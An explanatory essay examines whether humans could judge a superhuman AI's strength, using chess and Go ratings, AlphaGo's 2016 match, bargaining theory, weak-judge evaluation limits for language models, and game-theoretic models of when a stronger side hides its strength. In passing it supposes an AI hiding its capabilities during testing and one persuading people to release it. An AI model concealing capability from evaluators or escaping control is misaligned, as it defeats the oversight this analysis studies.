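# Whether humans could tell how strong a superhuman AI is

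## What judging a stronger opponent involves

In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul. Lee was one of the strongest players in the game's history. He was the favourite and had predicted that he would win by a landslide.

Lee's mistake is only one case from one game, but it raises a general question. If people faced an AI system more capable than themselves, could they tell that it was stronger, by how much, and whether they had already lost to it? People who argue about whether humans would concede to such a system, bargain with it or fight it usually assume some answer. Much of the relevant evidence comes from chess and Go, because humans have lost to machines at both games and the moves were recorded.

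The capability gap is the difference in ability between two agents at a stated task or contest. A gap is legible if the weaker side can judge it correctly from what it can observe. A system is superhuman at a task if it is reliably better than the best humans at that task. A superhuman system can still lose occasionally, as AlphaGo did in the fourth game of its match in Seoul.

### Four things the weaker side might know

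"Knowing that the opponent is stronger" can mean any of these:

1. knowing that there is a gap at all;
2. knowing how large it is;
3. knowing by what means the opponent will win;
4. knowing whether the contest is already lost.

A tenant who represents herself in court against her landlord's experienced barrister knows at once that the barrister is the better advocate. But she can't tell whether he is an ordinary barrister or one of the best in the country, since either would be far beyond her. She also can't predict which clause of the lease or which question in cross-examination will lose her the case, because if she could, she would have prepared for it. The judge may decide against her an hour before she notices that anything has gone wrong.

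She learned the one thing she does know from the man's profession, before he spoke. Otherwise she would have had to work it out from his questions, and good questions don't always look impressive to somebody who can't see where they lead. A newly built AI system has no such professional record.

A person can also make one of the four judgements correctly without being able to make another. A chess player who looks up her opponent's rating learns how large the gap between them is, but not how she will lose. A player who sees that she cannot avoid checkmate knows she has lost this game, but she may still be the better player. So evidence that people are good at one of these judgements is only weak evidence that they are good at the others.

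### Why it matters whether the gap is legible

A side that gives way because it expects to lose a fight has to believe that its opponent is stronger. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what can happen when the two sides disagree about their relative strength. Fearon starts with the puzzle of why rational states go to war. War harms both sides, so they ought to be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

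In his example, two bargainers are dividing $100. Instead of agreeing, they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost A and B fractions a and b of the prize. If neither side likes or dislikes risk, both do better with any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b than they would by fighting.

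Now suppose each side is certain it would win. Each expects war to be worth $80, so their demands total $160, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

The same arithmetic with unequal sides shows how much the sides can misjudge their chances and still settle. Suppose the stronger side has a 95 percent chance of winning and knows it. It will hold out for at least $75. If the weaker side thinks the odds are even, it will hold out for $30, the demands will add up to $105, and there will be a war. But if the weaker side puts its own chances at 40 percent, which is still far too high, it will accept a little over $20, and a deal is possible. In general, a deal is impossible only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 + a + b. So the weaker side can misjudge the gap quite badly and still reach a deal, and the more destructive the fight would be, the larger its error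 can be.

Fearon argues that disagreement about relative strength does not by itself explain war, because two sides that would both lose by fighting have every reason to share what they know first. They fail to do so because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. If a mere announcement could win concessions, weak and strong states alike would make it, so the listener would learn nothing. An informative signal has to be one that a weaker state would be unwilling to send, such as a mobilisation that itself risks war.

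Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders, like most European observers, believed that their forces could almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew what a decade of reform and training had done for their own army. They could not usefully share this, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia refused to make real concessions, and then lost the war. Fearon adds in his notes that the British, as recent allies of Japan, had a better idea of its strength than the rest of Europe did.

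Fearon's account seems to need qualifying before it is applied to a human facing a more capable machine. He follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so he attributes disagreement to information that one side lacks. He sets aside cases where both sides see the same facts but one cannot cope with the complexity, because he considers this bounded rationality and outside his subject. Those cases can hardly be set aside when a weaker mind is judging a stronger one. Lee, for example, could see every stone that AlphaGo put on the board, so both had the same information about the position.

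A correct estimate also does not guarantee peace. Fearon shows that states that agree about their relative power can still fight, because one misjudges how willing the other is to bear the losses of war, or because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. A declining state may attack because it correctly sees that its rival will soon be stronger and able to dictate terms. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to states racing to build superintelligence, and puts more weight on the difficulty of keeping bargains than on hidden strength. Humans watching an AI system improve would have the same problem as the declining state.

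### Go and chess, briefly

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19 (American Go Association, 1991), with Black moving first. Stones do not move once placed, but a player can capture an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it. The aim is to surround more of the board than the opponent. When neither player sees anything left to gain, they stop and count territory, and White normally receives extra points for moving second (7.5 in Seoul). A win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty, so the final margin is a poor guide to how much better the winner was.

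Even a slight difference in strength generally decides a game of Go unless the players adjust for it, according to the University of Bristol's *Basic rules*. Players therefore use handicaps, which give the weaker side an advantage. In Go, the weaker player takes Black and places several extra stones before White's first move. In chess, the stronger player can start with a piece missing.

A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack that the enemy king cannot escape. Many games between good players end in a draw, which gives each player half a point.

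In both games a player may also resign before the rules have decided the result. All five games in Seoul ended in resignation, including the one that AlphaGo lost. FIDE's *Article 5*, part of the international chess federation's laws of chess, makes a resignation final at once, unless the opponent could not give checkmate by any possible series of legal moves, in which case the game is a draw. Otherwise nobody checks whether the player was right to give up. By resigning, a player publicly judges the game lost, and players can misjudge this by resigning a game they could have saved or by playing on in one that is lost.

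Whether a position is "lost" also depends on the opponent, since one that is hopeless against a champion may be playable against a beginner. In practice, the important measure is win probability, the chance of winning from a given position against a given opponent. A player who misjudges the opponent will misjudge that too. Researchers check such judgements with engines, programs that play chess or Go or evaluate positions. The best engines are now much stronger than any human, so they can be used to check what a human player saw or missed, although their evaluations usually assume good play from both sides afterwards.

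### Putting a number on the gap

Chess players have a standard measure of strength, the Elo rating, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings mean anything. From the difference between two players one can predict the expected score, the share of the points that a player should take from the opponent. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the formula that US Chess uses. With d as the rating difference in the player's favour,

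expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 200, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. For d = 400 it is 1/1.1, or 0.91. For d = 800 it is 1/1.01, or 0.99. Since a draw counts as half a win, an expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, tested the Elo formula on about 2.1 million games between humans rated 2000 or higher and found it largely accurate. The formula leaves out the advantage of moving first, worth about 35 points, and somewhat underestimates how well underdogs do. It predicts that a player rated 2400 with the first move against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2872, should score about 6 percent. Berg's fitted model predicts about 15 percent, though he warns that the estimate may be off at such an extreme.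 In games between engines, the favourite did better than the formula predicts. Neither of his databases contains games between humans and engines, the case that matters most here.

The bigger difficulty is that the curve flattens. Increasing the rating gap from 400 points to 800 raises the stronger player's expected score only from 0.91 to 0.99, and any larger gap can add at most another 0.01. Ignoring draws, a player would lose ten games in a row about 39 percent of the time against an opponent 400 points stronger, 90 percent of the time at 800 points, and 99 percent of the time at 1200. Ten straight losses are therefore good evidence of a large gap but barely help distinguish 800 points from 1200.

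In its rating regulations, FIDE (2023) calls the rating difference behind a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and prints 800 as a notional figure. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 playing someone rated 1900. The formula above gives the grandmaster an expected score of 0.987, but FIDE's table, which follows a slightly different curve and rounds to whole percentages, gives 100 percent, so his rating does not change if he wins.

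Even a perfectly measured rating shows only that one player is stronger and by how much. Nobody can tell from it how the stronger player will win, or whether the weaker player's current position is already lost.

### Three observers

How legible a gap is depends on who is looking, and three kinds of observer come up again and again in the evidence.

A player judging her opponent during a game has only that game to go on, limited time, and a stake in the result. Only she can set problems at that moment and see how her opponent handles them, but she sees her opponent's strength only where her own moves happen to require it. If she loses to a quiet move whose purpose she never understood, she may well blame her own mistake.

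Someone studying the record of a game can take as long as they like, trace the result back to the move that caused it, and consult an engine. Without the engine, however, they are judging moves better than their own. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines a 1970 plan to measure chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. He argues that the method would have worked for decades, then failed in the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won.

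A tester can run a thousand games, add handicaps, or bring in other opponents. Manheim thinks a grandmaster who simply played against an engine could not necessarily tell whether it was slightly better than him or strongly superhuman, and that we know the difference because people rank engines by having them play one another. This avoids the flattening of the curve, since a chain of opponents, each moderately better than the last, can measure a gap too large for any single pairing. It requires a contest with a clear result and other strong players, and Manheim worries that much of what people want from AI systems, such as medical treatment, offers neither.

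People would also have to test an AI system's strength before any conflict with it. In an actual conflict with a more capable system, they would be its opponents and would have only one contest. Anything they knew from repeated trials would have to come from earlier testing, when the system might have had reasons not to show its strength.

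## Theory: what a weaker agent can infer about a stronger one

Until somebody tests a new AI system, people can judge its strength only from what they see it do. Several writers have argued that people will judge badly if the system is much stronger than they are.

The claim that people can't tell apart levels of ability too far above their own goes back at least to *The Level Above Mine* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI. His example is somebody who earnestly told him that he was really bright and ought to go to college. He suggests that levels more than about one standard deviation above the observer start to blur together, but calls this a "cool-sounding wild guess". If the guess is right and ability follows a bell curve, an average person can't distinguish among the top sixth of the population.

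Yudkowsky's anecdotes fit the claim only partly. A friend who had been reading the physicist E. T. Jaynes compared Jaynes to a thousand-year-old vampire. When Yudkowsky asked whether he gave the same impression, the friend said no. Another acquaintance, asked to name somebody with more natural intelligence than Yudkowsky, thought of the mathematician John Conway. If these two people were judging people above their own level, they could still rank them, although Conway's fame may have helped.

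Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Above-Average AI Scientists*, adds that there are levels of skill above even the best person in the world at something, but nobody is at them. He doubts that the best physicist in ancient Greece could have imagined Newton. If so, the leading experts in a field, whom one would ask about a superhuman machine, have the least practice at judging anyone better than themselves.

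### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it and told him that he couldn't write this story, adding, "Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, is named after Vinge and develops the editor's point into an argument.

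IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If a player could predict every move Deep Blue would make, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must sometimes fail to predict its moves, but can still predict that it will win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of less confidence about what an agent will do and more confidence about where its actions will lead.

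Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess program, RandomBlue. Before each move, a human player writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random, with those probabilities. She therefore has the same expectations about each move from either program, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

She should also react in opposite ways to a move she thought unlikely. If Deep Blue plays it, its search has probably found something better than anything she considered, so her prospects are worse than she thought. If RandomBlue plays it, the random draw has probably produced a bad move, so her prospects have improved.

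Suppose she doesn't know which of the two she is playing. She can't tell from the next move, because she thought both opponents were equally likely to play it. She has to wait until the position is clearly good or clearly bad for her. People watching an unfamiliar AI system do something odd face much the same problem. Whether they suspect a deep idea or see a blunder will depend on whether they already think the system is strong.

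Arbital argues that people can know some things about minds smarter than their own. Someone who found a giant, well-designed alien machine might infer that its builders were superhumanly intelligent without knowing what they wanted. The finder could recognise, for instance, that superconducting cables were an efficient way to carry power without knowing what the power was for. So people may be able to tell that an agent is smarter than they are from the quality of what it builds, even if its individual decisions puzzle them.

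Vingean uncertainty also disappears in very simple domains. Most adults know the best way to play noughts and crosses, so no machine can surprise them by playing it better. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that even Deep Blue and AlphaGo fit the argument only under time limits, presumably because a person with long enough could work through the same calculations by hand. The objection is right in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to follow one second of its search.

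### Moves that look like mistakes

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, applied these ideas to the match in Seoul while AlphaGo was on its way to winning the third game. Professionals had thought AlphaGo was making mistakes, in games that looked even to them until it won, but Yudkowsky thought the professionals were wrong.

His argument relies on instrumental efficiency, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines relative to an observer. An agent is instrumentally efficient if, by its own preferences, its strategy always does at least as well as the best one the observer can think of. An efficient agent can still make errors, but the observer can't systematically predict them. Yudkowsky compares this to the stock market, where a price may move a long way tomorrow but an ordinary person can't predict the direction. So if a professional thinks X is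 the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, he should conclude that X was worse than he thought or that Y was better.

Anyone who accepts this about a program accepts that it is at least as strong as he is. But he can't then work out how much stronger it is by counting its errors, because he can't detect them. A program well above his level and one vastly above it would look equally faultless to him.

The rule also requires good evidence that the agent really is efficient. After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that AlphaGo's loss at least partly invalidated it. He now thought that most of AlphaGo's stupid-looking moves were too clever for humans to follow, but that a few were actually stupid. He called the program "superhuman with bugs". He also coined the term "Kasparov Window" for the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but a human can still learn its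 flaws and sometimes beat it, and said that this stage might last longer than he had thought. An observer who followed his original rule would have taken AlphaGo's real mistakes for good moves and so overrated it. Yudkowsky maintained that the rule still applied unchanged to chess engines, which had been far better than humans for years.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if its best strategies can lie outside those an observer can consider. The agent is strongly uncontainable if the observer can see a strategy and still not understand why it works.

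His example is somebody in the 11th century who wants to know how people in the 21st will cool their houses. Suppose this person has enough computing power to search huge numbers of designs, but only 11th-century knowledge to judge them by. He might see promise in a design that evaporates water inside the house, because he knows that sweat cools the skin. But he would reject a diagram of an air conditioner. He doesn't know how pressure and heat are related, so it would look to him like an arbitrary arrangement of parts.

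The example makes it plausible that some excellent strategies look worthless to a weaker observer, but it doesn't show how many of a superhuman agent's best strategies would be like the air conditioner rather than the evaporating water.

How uncontainable an agent is also depends on the domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but he knows it won't knock the board over. Yudkowsky considers Go a mild case, because people know all of its rules. He expects far more incomprehensible strategies in domains that people understand poorly, such as the human brain. An AI trying to persuade somebody to release it might use methods that nobody could have recognised as effective beforehand.

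### Why the stronger side may see more

The stronger agent doesn't seem to have the same trouble with the weaker one. A chess master can work out roughly what a beginner will notice, because she can do all of his thinking and more. The beginner can't work out what she will notice, because he would need to be as good as she is to reproduce her thinking.

Some economists build this asymmetry into their models of how people play games. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) illustrates its model with a contest in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the model, players who do no steps of reasoning pick at random, so their picks average 50. A one-step player assumes that everyone else picks at random, and so chooses two thirds of 50, or about 33.

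In the older "level-k" version, a two-step player assumes everybody else is a one-step player and chooses 22. Camerer and colleagues assume instead that she expects a mixture of zero-step and one-step players and knows their true proportions. If people average 1.5 steps, her mixture is 40 percent zero-step and 60 percent one-step. She then expects an average choice of 40 and chooses about 27.

In general, let f(h) be the share of players who do h steps of reasoning. A player who does k steps believes that the share doing h steps is

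g(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)) if h < k, and 0 otherwise.

So each player is right about the relative numbers of people who reason less deeply than she does, but is certain that nobody else reasons at least as deeply. The model also has the same computational asymmetry as the chess example, because a player who does k steps performs all the calculations of the players below her and then combines them.

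Fully rational players who expected one another to be rational would all choose zero, but groups new to the game usually average between 20 and 35. The model explains the results of nearly 100 games with average depths of between one and two steps. When Camerer and colleagues changed the model so that players could recognise others at their own level, it fitted worse on the five data sets they tried.

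But people's choices are only indirect evidence of what they believe about deeper reasoners. Someone may choose 33 because she can't think any further, or because she doubts that the others will. Camerer and colleagues defend the assumption that players expect others to reason less deeply than they do, citing the limits of working memory and evidence that people overrate their relative skill. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) reports significant evidence of such beliefs in some games, from experiments designed to distinguish them from a rival explanation.

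The assumption is probably too strong for a human facing a machine. A beginner playing a grandmaster knows that the grandmaster will think further ahead, even though the beginner can't reproduce the thinking. People also respond to results, as when the same group plays the number game repeatedly and the average falls close to zero.

A stronger agent does not necessarily use its advantage. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo probably had no model of humans at all and played Lee as if he were another copy of AlphaGo.

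### How much one move can reveal

Even an observer who could always tell which of two moves was better would need to see many moves before she could tell which of two players was better. A rough model gives an idea of how many.

Chess ratings run from about 800 for a weak player to about 3500 for the best engines. A difference of 300 points is enough to tell two players apart fairly reliably, so chess has roughly ten distinguishable levels. A game can be modeled as 30 independent contests, one per move, with the game going to whoever wins more of them. Over n contests, the better player's expected lead grows in proportion to n, while the effect of luck grows only in proportion to √n. A whole game therefore distinguishes players √30 times as well as a single move does. If a game can distinguish ten levels, one move can distinguish only 10/√30, or about 1.8.

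By the Elo formula, a player who is 300 points stronger should take about 85 percent of the points over a series of games. In this model, the stronger player would win slightly under 60 percent of the single-move contests. The model overstates how well an observer could tell the players apart, because it assumes that she can score each contest correctly, which she often can't do if both players are better than she is.

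In chess, rare blunders may instead decide games between competent players, who make equally good moves the rest of the time. Suppose the stronger player blunders once in 200 moves and the weaker one once in 50. In a 30-move game, the stronger player has a 14 percent chance of blundering at least once, and the weaker player a 45 percent chance. But an observer who saw one randomly chosen move from each would find no difference between them more than 97 percent of the time.

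In that case, blunders provide almost all the evidence of a player's strength, and an observer who recognises one learns nearly as much from it as from watching the whole game. But a weaker observer is likely to miss it, because a position that leads a strong player to blunder would probably have led her to blunder too.

A proposed experiment could show how well people cope with this. A chess player would play a series of games with advice from an engine of about his own strength, to measure their rating as a team. He would then repeat this with stronger engines. Next, he would get advice from two engines at once, without knowing which was stronger. In one version, he would see only each engine's top move and its score for the position. In a second, he could also see the continuations. In the freest version, he could use the engines however he liked within his time limit, even playing them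 against each other.

If he can identify the better adviser, his rating should come close to the one he achieved with that engine alone. If he can only guess, and games are made up of many small contests, his rating should fall about halfway between the ones he achieved with each engine separately. But if following one blunder is enough to lose a game, guessing should leave him close to his rating with the worse engine.

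The most useful comparison would test whether a human player finds it easier to tell apart engines rated 1800 and 2100 or engines rated 2700 and 3300. There may be a rating above which the player can only guess. The player might even do worse than chance, by picking the weaker engine because its moves look more like their own. This experiment is still only a proposal, and it would be awkward to run because stronger players draw more often and weak engines make mistakes that humans don't.

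### When the judge is weaker than the system

AI developers often ask one language model to mark another's answers, because expert markers are slow and expensive. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examines what happens when the model under test is better than its judge.

The judge may rank models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and gives a model a mark whenever the model's answer matches its own. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, a model earns a mark only by being wrong too, so A scores 95 and B scores 85.

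| | Correct answers | Marks from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |

Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no questions if every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fully meet this condition, but the ranking was still badly out of order when the team used Llama 3 70B to judge the ten best models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Llama itself had answered 79 percent of the questions correctly.

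A tester can correct for the judge's bias by asking experts to mark a sample of the same answers and measuring how far the judge is off. The main theorem limits how much this can save. Let b be the model's true score, meaning the share of its answers that are right. Let AG be the judge's agreement rate, the share of answers on which the judge's mark matches the true one. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Then

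if 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the judge's marks can multiply the effective number of expert marks by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), which is at most 2 under the theorem's condition. So 1,000 expert marks, combined with any number of judge marks, give an estimate no more precise than 2,000 expert marks alone would. For a model with a true score of 90 percent, the best possible correction would reduce the standard error from about 0.95 percentage points to about 0.67.

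The condition AG ≤ b means that the judge misjudges at least as many answers as the model gets wrong. For example, a model might get 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge might misjudge 50 of the 1,000. If the judge misses 25 of the model's 50 errors and rejects 25 correct answers, half of the answers it rejects are right, even though 95 percent of its judgments are correct.

The theorem covers randomly drawn answers that are either right or wrong, and unbiased estimation methods that assume nothing about where the judge's errors come from. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the standard correction method when judges can express degrees of confidence. That limit rises as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each expert mark could be worth up to four expert marks used without the judge.

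In the experiments, the saving was usually well below a factor of two. With simple right-or-wrong marks, it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The judges were therefore most useful for measuring models weaker than themselves, an asymmetry one would expect from the simulation argument.

Even a judge that agrees with the truth 85 percent of the time could bias a model's score by as much as 15 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, a tester can then trust the judge's ranking of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

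Better methods can still help with some tasks. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies how to pick out the best few models from a judge's comparisons. With Llama as the judge, choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised the share of top models found from 0.50 to only 0.51, because it was refining a ranking distorted by the judge's bias. Modelling that bias instead raised the share to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

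Dorner and colleagues note that their results also apply to human graders. If people misjudge an AI system's answers at least as often as the system gets them wrong, their judgments can't replace many of the known correct answers needed to test it. A tester with enough correct answers from another source, such as an experiment or a finished game, can measure the system however strong it is.

### What the weaker side can check

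Yudkowsky's 11th-century observer sees only a diagram of an air conditioner. If somebody built it and switched it on, he would feel the cold air and know that it worked, without understanding pressure or heat. Similarly, anyone who can count territory can see who has won a game of Go. So results, like ratings, can show that a gap exists and how large it is, but not how the stronger side wins. They also show that a contest is lost only after it has ended, which is too late in a real conflict.

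People can also often check a solution that they could never have found. Finding the two prime factors of a large number takes a long time, but anyone who has both can multiply them and compare the result. Dorner and colleagues make an exception for tasks like this, where judging an answer is much easier than producing it. On such tasks, a weaker judge can reduce the number of expert marks needed by more than half. If the stronger side shows its solution, checking it can reveal how that side will win, or that a position is already lost. It reveals less about the size of the gap in ability, because a solved problem shows only that the solver is at least good enough to solve it.

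Moves in a game are often harder to check than the factors of a number, because a winning plan has to work against every defence. Suppose a chess engine announces checkmate in three moves and gives its answer to each possible reply. If the defender has 30 legal replies each time, a person checking the claim has 30 × 30 = 900 lines to examine. For checkmate in five, the number is 810,000. Many of those lines would be trivial, but most strong moves don't force checkmate. Their advantage may appear only 50 moves later, and there is no short way to check them.

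Another reply to Yudkowsky is that people can understand superhuman play better than his air conditioner example suggests. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and it rediscovered openings that humans had played for centuries. Researchers found that its neural network computes many quantities that human players also use, such as the balance of pieces. Experts can usually say what is good and bad about one of its moves, even if they can't say why it was better than the alternative. So in chess, at least, people can partly understand how a superhuman player wins.

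This doesn't make the size of the gap easier to see. If a machine wins by doing familiar things slightly better and making almost no mistakes, most of its moves will look like those of a good human player. It is also unclear how far the reply extends beyond chess. Noughts and crosses leaves no room for surprising play, and strong programs seem to have surprised experts more in Go than in chess. Domains with more possible strategies, and with rules people only partly know, may allow even more surprises.

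## When a stronger side would show or hide its strength

A chess engine plays the best move it can find, whoever is watching. But a stronger side that cares what the weaker side believes can choose which abilities to show, so the weaker side's evidence depends partly on what the stronger side wants to reveal. Economists and political scientists have worked out some conditions under which a side benefits from showing its strength, and some under which it benefits more from hiding it.

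### Why people might take silence for weakness

The main reason to expect a stronger side to show its strength comes from a model of selling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product's quality. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. If revealing the data costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she should assume that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best response is to reveal everything. The economist Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year.

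The same reasoning applies to strength. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be at any level from 1 to 10, and always gains by seeming stronger. If no opponent revealed its level, an observer would guess the average, 5.5, so opponents at levels 6 to 10 would gain by proving their strength. Once they did, only opponents at levels 1 to 5 would be silent, and the observer would lower her guess for a silent opponent to 3. Opponents at levels 4 and 5 would then gain by proving their strength too. Her guess would fall to 2 and then to 1.5, until only an opponent at level 1 stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling.

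Real people don't follow this reasoning all the way. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple version of the game as an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* People with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who made the same mistake about strength would overrate opponents that were silent because they had nothing to show.

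The argument also requires an observer who knows that there is something to show. If a company publishes no rating for its new chess program, the program may be weak, or it may not have been tested. The argument also assumes that the opponent always gains by seeming stronger. This is true of Milgrom's salesman, who never loses a sale because the buyer thinks too highly of his product, but a military power can lose a battle because its enemy took it seriously.

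### When the other side can prepare

In the autumn of 1950, the American government had to judge whether China would fight if UN forces advanced into North Korea. China had issued warnings, but it had not visibly mobilised or prepared Beijing for air raids, and the Americans decided the risk was negligible. By late November, China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, marching them over mountain roads and hiding them by day. American commanders still believed that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops when the Chinese counterattacked and defeated the UN offensive.

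China hid the army that might have persuaded the Americans to halt, which seems odd if it wanted to stop the advance. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev offers an explanation in *Feigning Weakness* (2010). A strong side wants its opponent to think it strong while they are bargaining, but weak if they end up fighting. If China had revealed its troops, the Americans might have stopped, or they might have bombed the troops before the battle began.

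A small example shows when surprise is worth more than a strong bargaining position. Two sides dispute a stake worth 1, and each loses 0.05 if they fight, whoever wins. The strong side would win a surprise fight with probability 0.95, so it expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 from attacking without warning. It could instead prove its strength, so that both sides know its chance of winning, and then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

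If the weak side can't do anything with this knowledge, it expects 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 from fighting. It would concede everything, so the strong side gets 1 by showing its strength. But suppose the weak side can prepare without losing anything, and this reduces the strong side's chance of winning to 0.70. The weak side now expects 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 from fighting and won't accept less. The strong side can bargain for only 0.75, so it does better to hide its strength and attack.

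| Strong side's chance of winning after it shows its strength | What it gets by showing | What it gets by surprise | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | show |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | either |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | hide |

In general, if the two sides' losses from fighting are a and b, the strong side hides its strength when the weak side's preparations would reduce the strong side's chance of winning by more than a + b, which is 0.10 here. More destructive fights therefore give the strong side less reason to hide. If each side's loss from fighting were 0.20, a surprise attack would be worth only 0.75 to the strong side, while showing its strength would get it 0.90 even against a prepared opponent.

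A side so far ahead that no preparation could help its opponent has no reason to hide its strength either, at least in this example. Hiding makes sense when a side's advantage is large but easy to counter.

The take-it-or-leave-it offer also matters because it gives the strong side everything the two sides save by not fighting. If they split the saving equally, the strong side would get less by showing its strength, and would hide it whenever preparation cut its chance of winning by more than 0.05. The strong side could also hide its strength and still bargain, but a weak side that thought the odds were even would concede at most 0.55.

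In Slantchev's own model, a challenger makes a demand of a defender. The challenger may be strong or weak, and the defender doesn't know which. If the defender refuses the demand, there is a war, and the defender must decide whether to prepare for it, which takes resources.

Let k be the cost of preparing, and let Δs and Δw be the amounts by which preparing would reduce a strong and a weak challenger's chance of winning. Slantchev assumes that k lies between Δw and Δs, so that preparing is worthwhile only against a strong challenger. The defender will prepare if it thinks the probability that the challenger is strong is higher than

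q* = (k − Δw) / (Δs − Δw).

In the outcome that Slantchev studies, weak challengers always make a modest demand. Strong ones sometimes make a larger demand, which reveals their strength, and sometimes make the modest one. If the defender initially thinks the challenger is strong with probability p, a strong challenger feigns weakness with probability

f = (1 − p)q* / (p(1 − q*)).

This is just often enough that a defender who hears a modest demand has a suspicion of exactly q* and still doesn't prepare.

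For example, suppose fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05 and preparing reduces the defender's by a further 0.10. A strong challenger beats an unprepared defender with probability 0.80 and a prepared one with probability 0.50. A weak challenger wins with probability 0.40 and 0.35 respectively. Then q* = 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. If the defender initially thinks that strong and weak challengers are equally likely, a strong challenger pretends to be weak a quarter of the time. When it shows its strength, it demands 0.65, and the defender refuses 60 percent of the time and fights prepared. When it hides its strength, it demands 0.53, which the defender always accepts. Either way, its average payoff is 0.53.

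When a strong challenger feigns weakness in this case, there is no war, and the defender never finds out how strong it was. Strong and weak challengers make the same modest demand, so the defender underrates strong challengers and overrates weak ones. A weak challenger gets 0.53 because the defender can't rule out that it is strong, but could get only 0.45 if it were known to be weak.

Slantchev finds, surprisingly, that a strong challenger feigns weakness less often the more it would gain from catching the defender unprepared, because a defender with more to lose from surprise prepares on less suspicion. If the challenger's chance of winning by surprise rises from 0.80 to 0.95, it feigns weakness only one time in seven. A weaker side that can't tell how strong its opponent is can still know how bad a surprise would be, and can prepare for that reason alone.

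Slantchev concludes that when an opponent hasn't made a costly show of strength, it isn't safe to infer that the opponent is weak. The Korean case illustrates this argument but doesn't test it. He notes that Mao hesitated for a long time, and that by the time Mao decided to intervene, it may have been impossible to deter the Americans without open Soviet support.

### Showing the effect but hiding the method

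Some kinds of strength are much easier to counter than others once the opponent knows about them. A new tank still works after the enemy has heard of it. But in the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret so that the Soviet navy wouldn't make its submarines quieter. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, report that after a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

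The Americans could have protected their method by telling the Soviets only that they could find Soviet submarines, but the Soviets might well not have believed them. Proving it would have helped the Soviets stop the Americans from finding the submarines.

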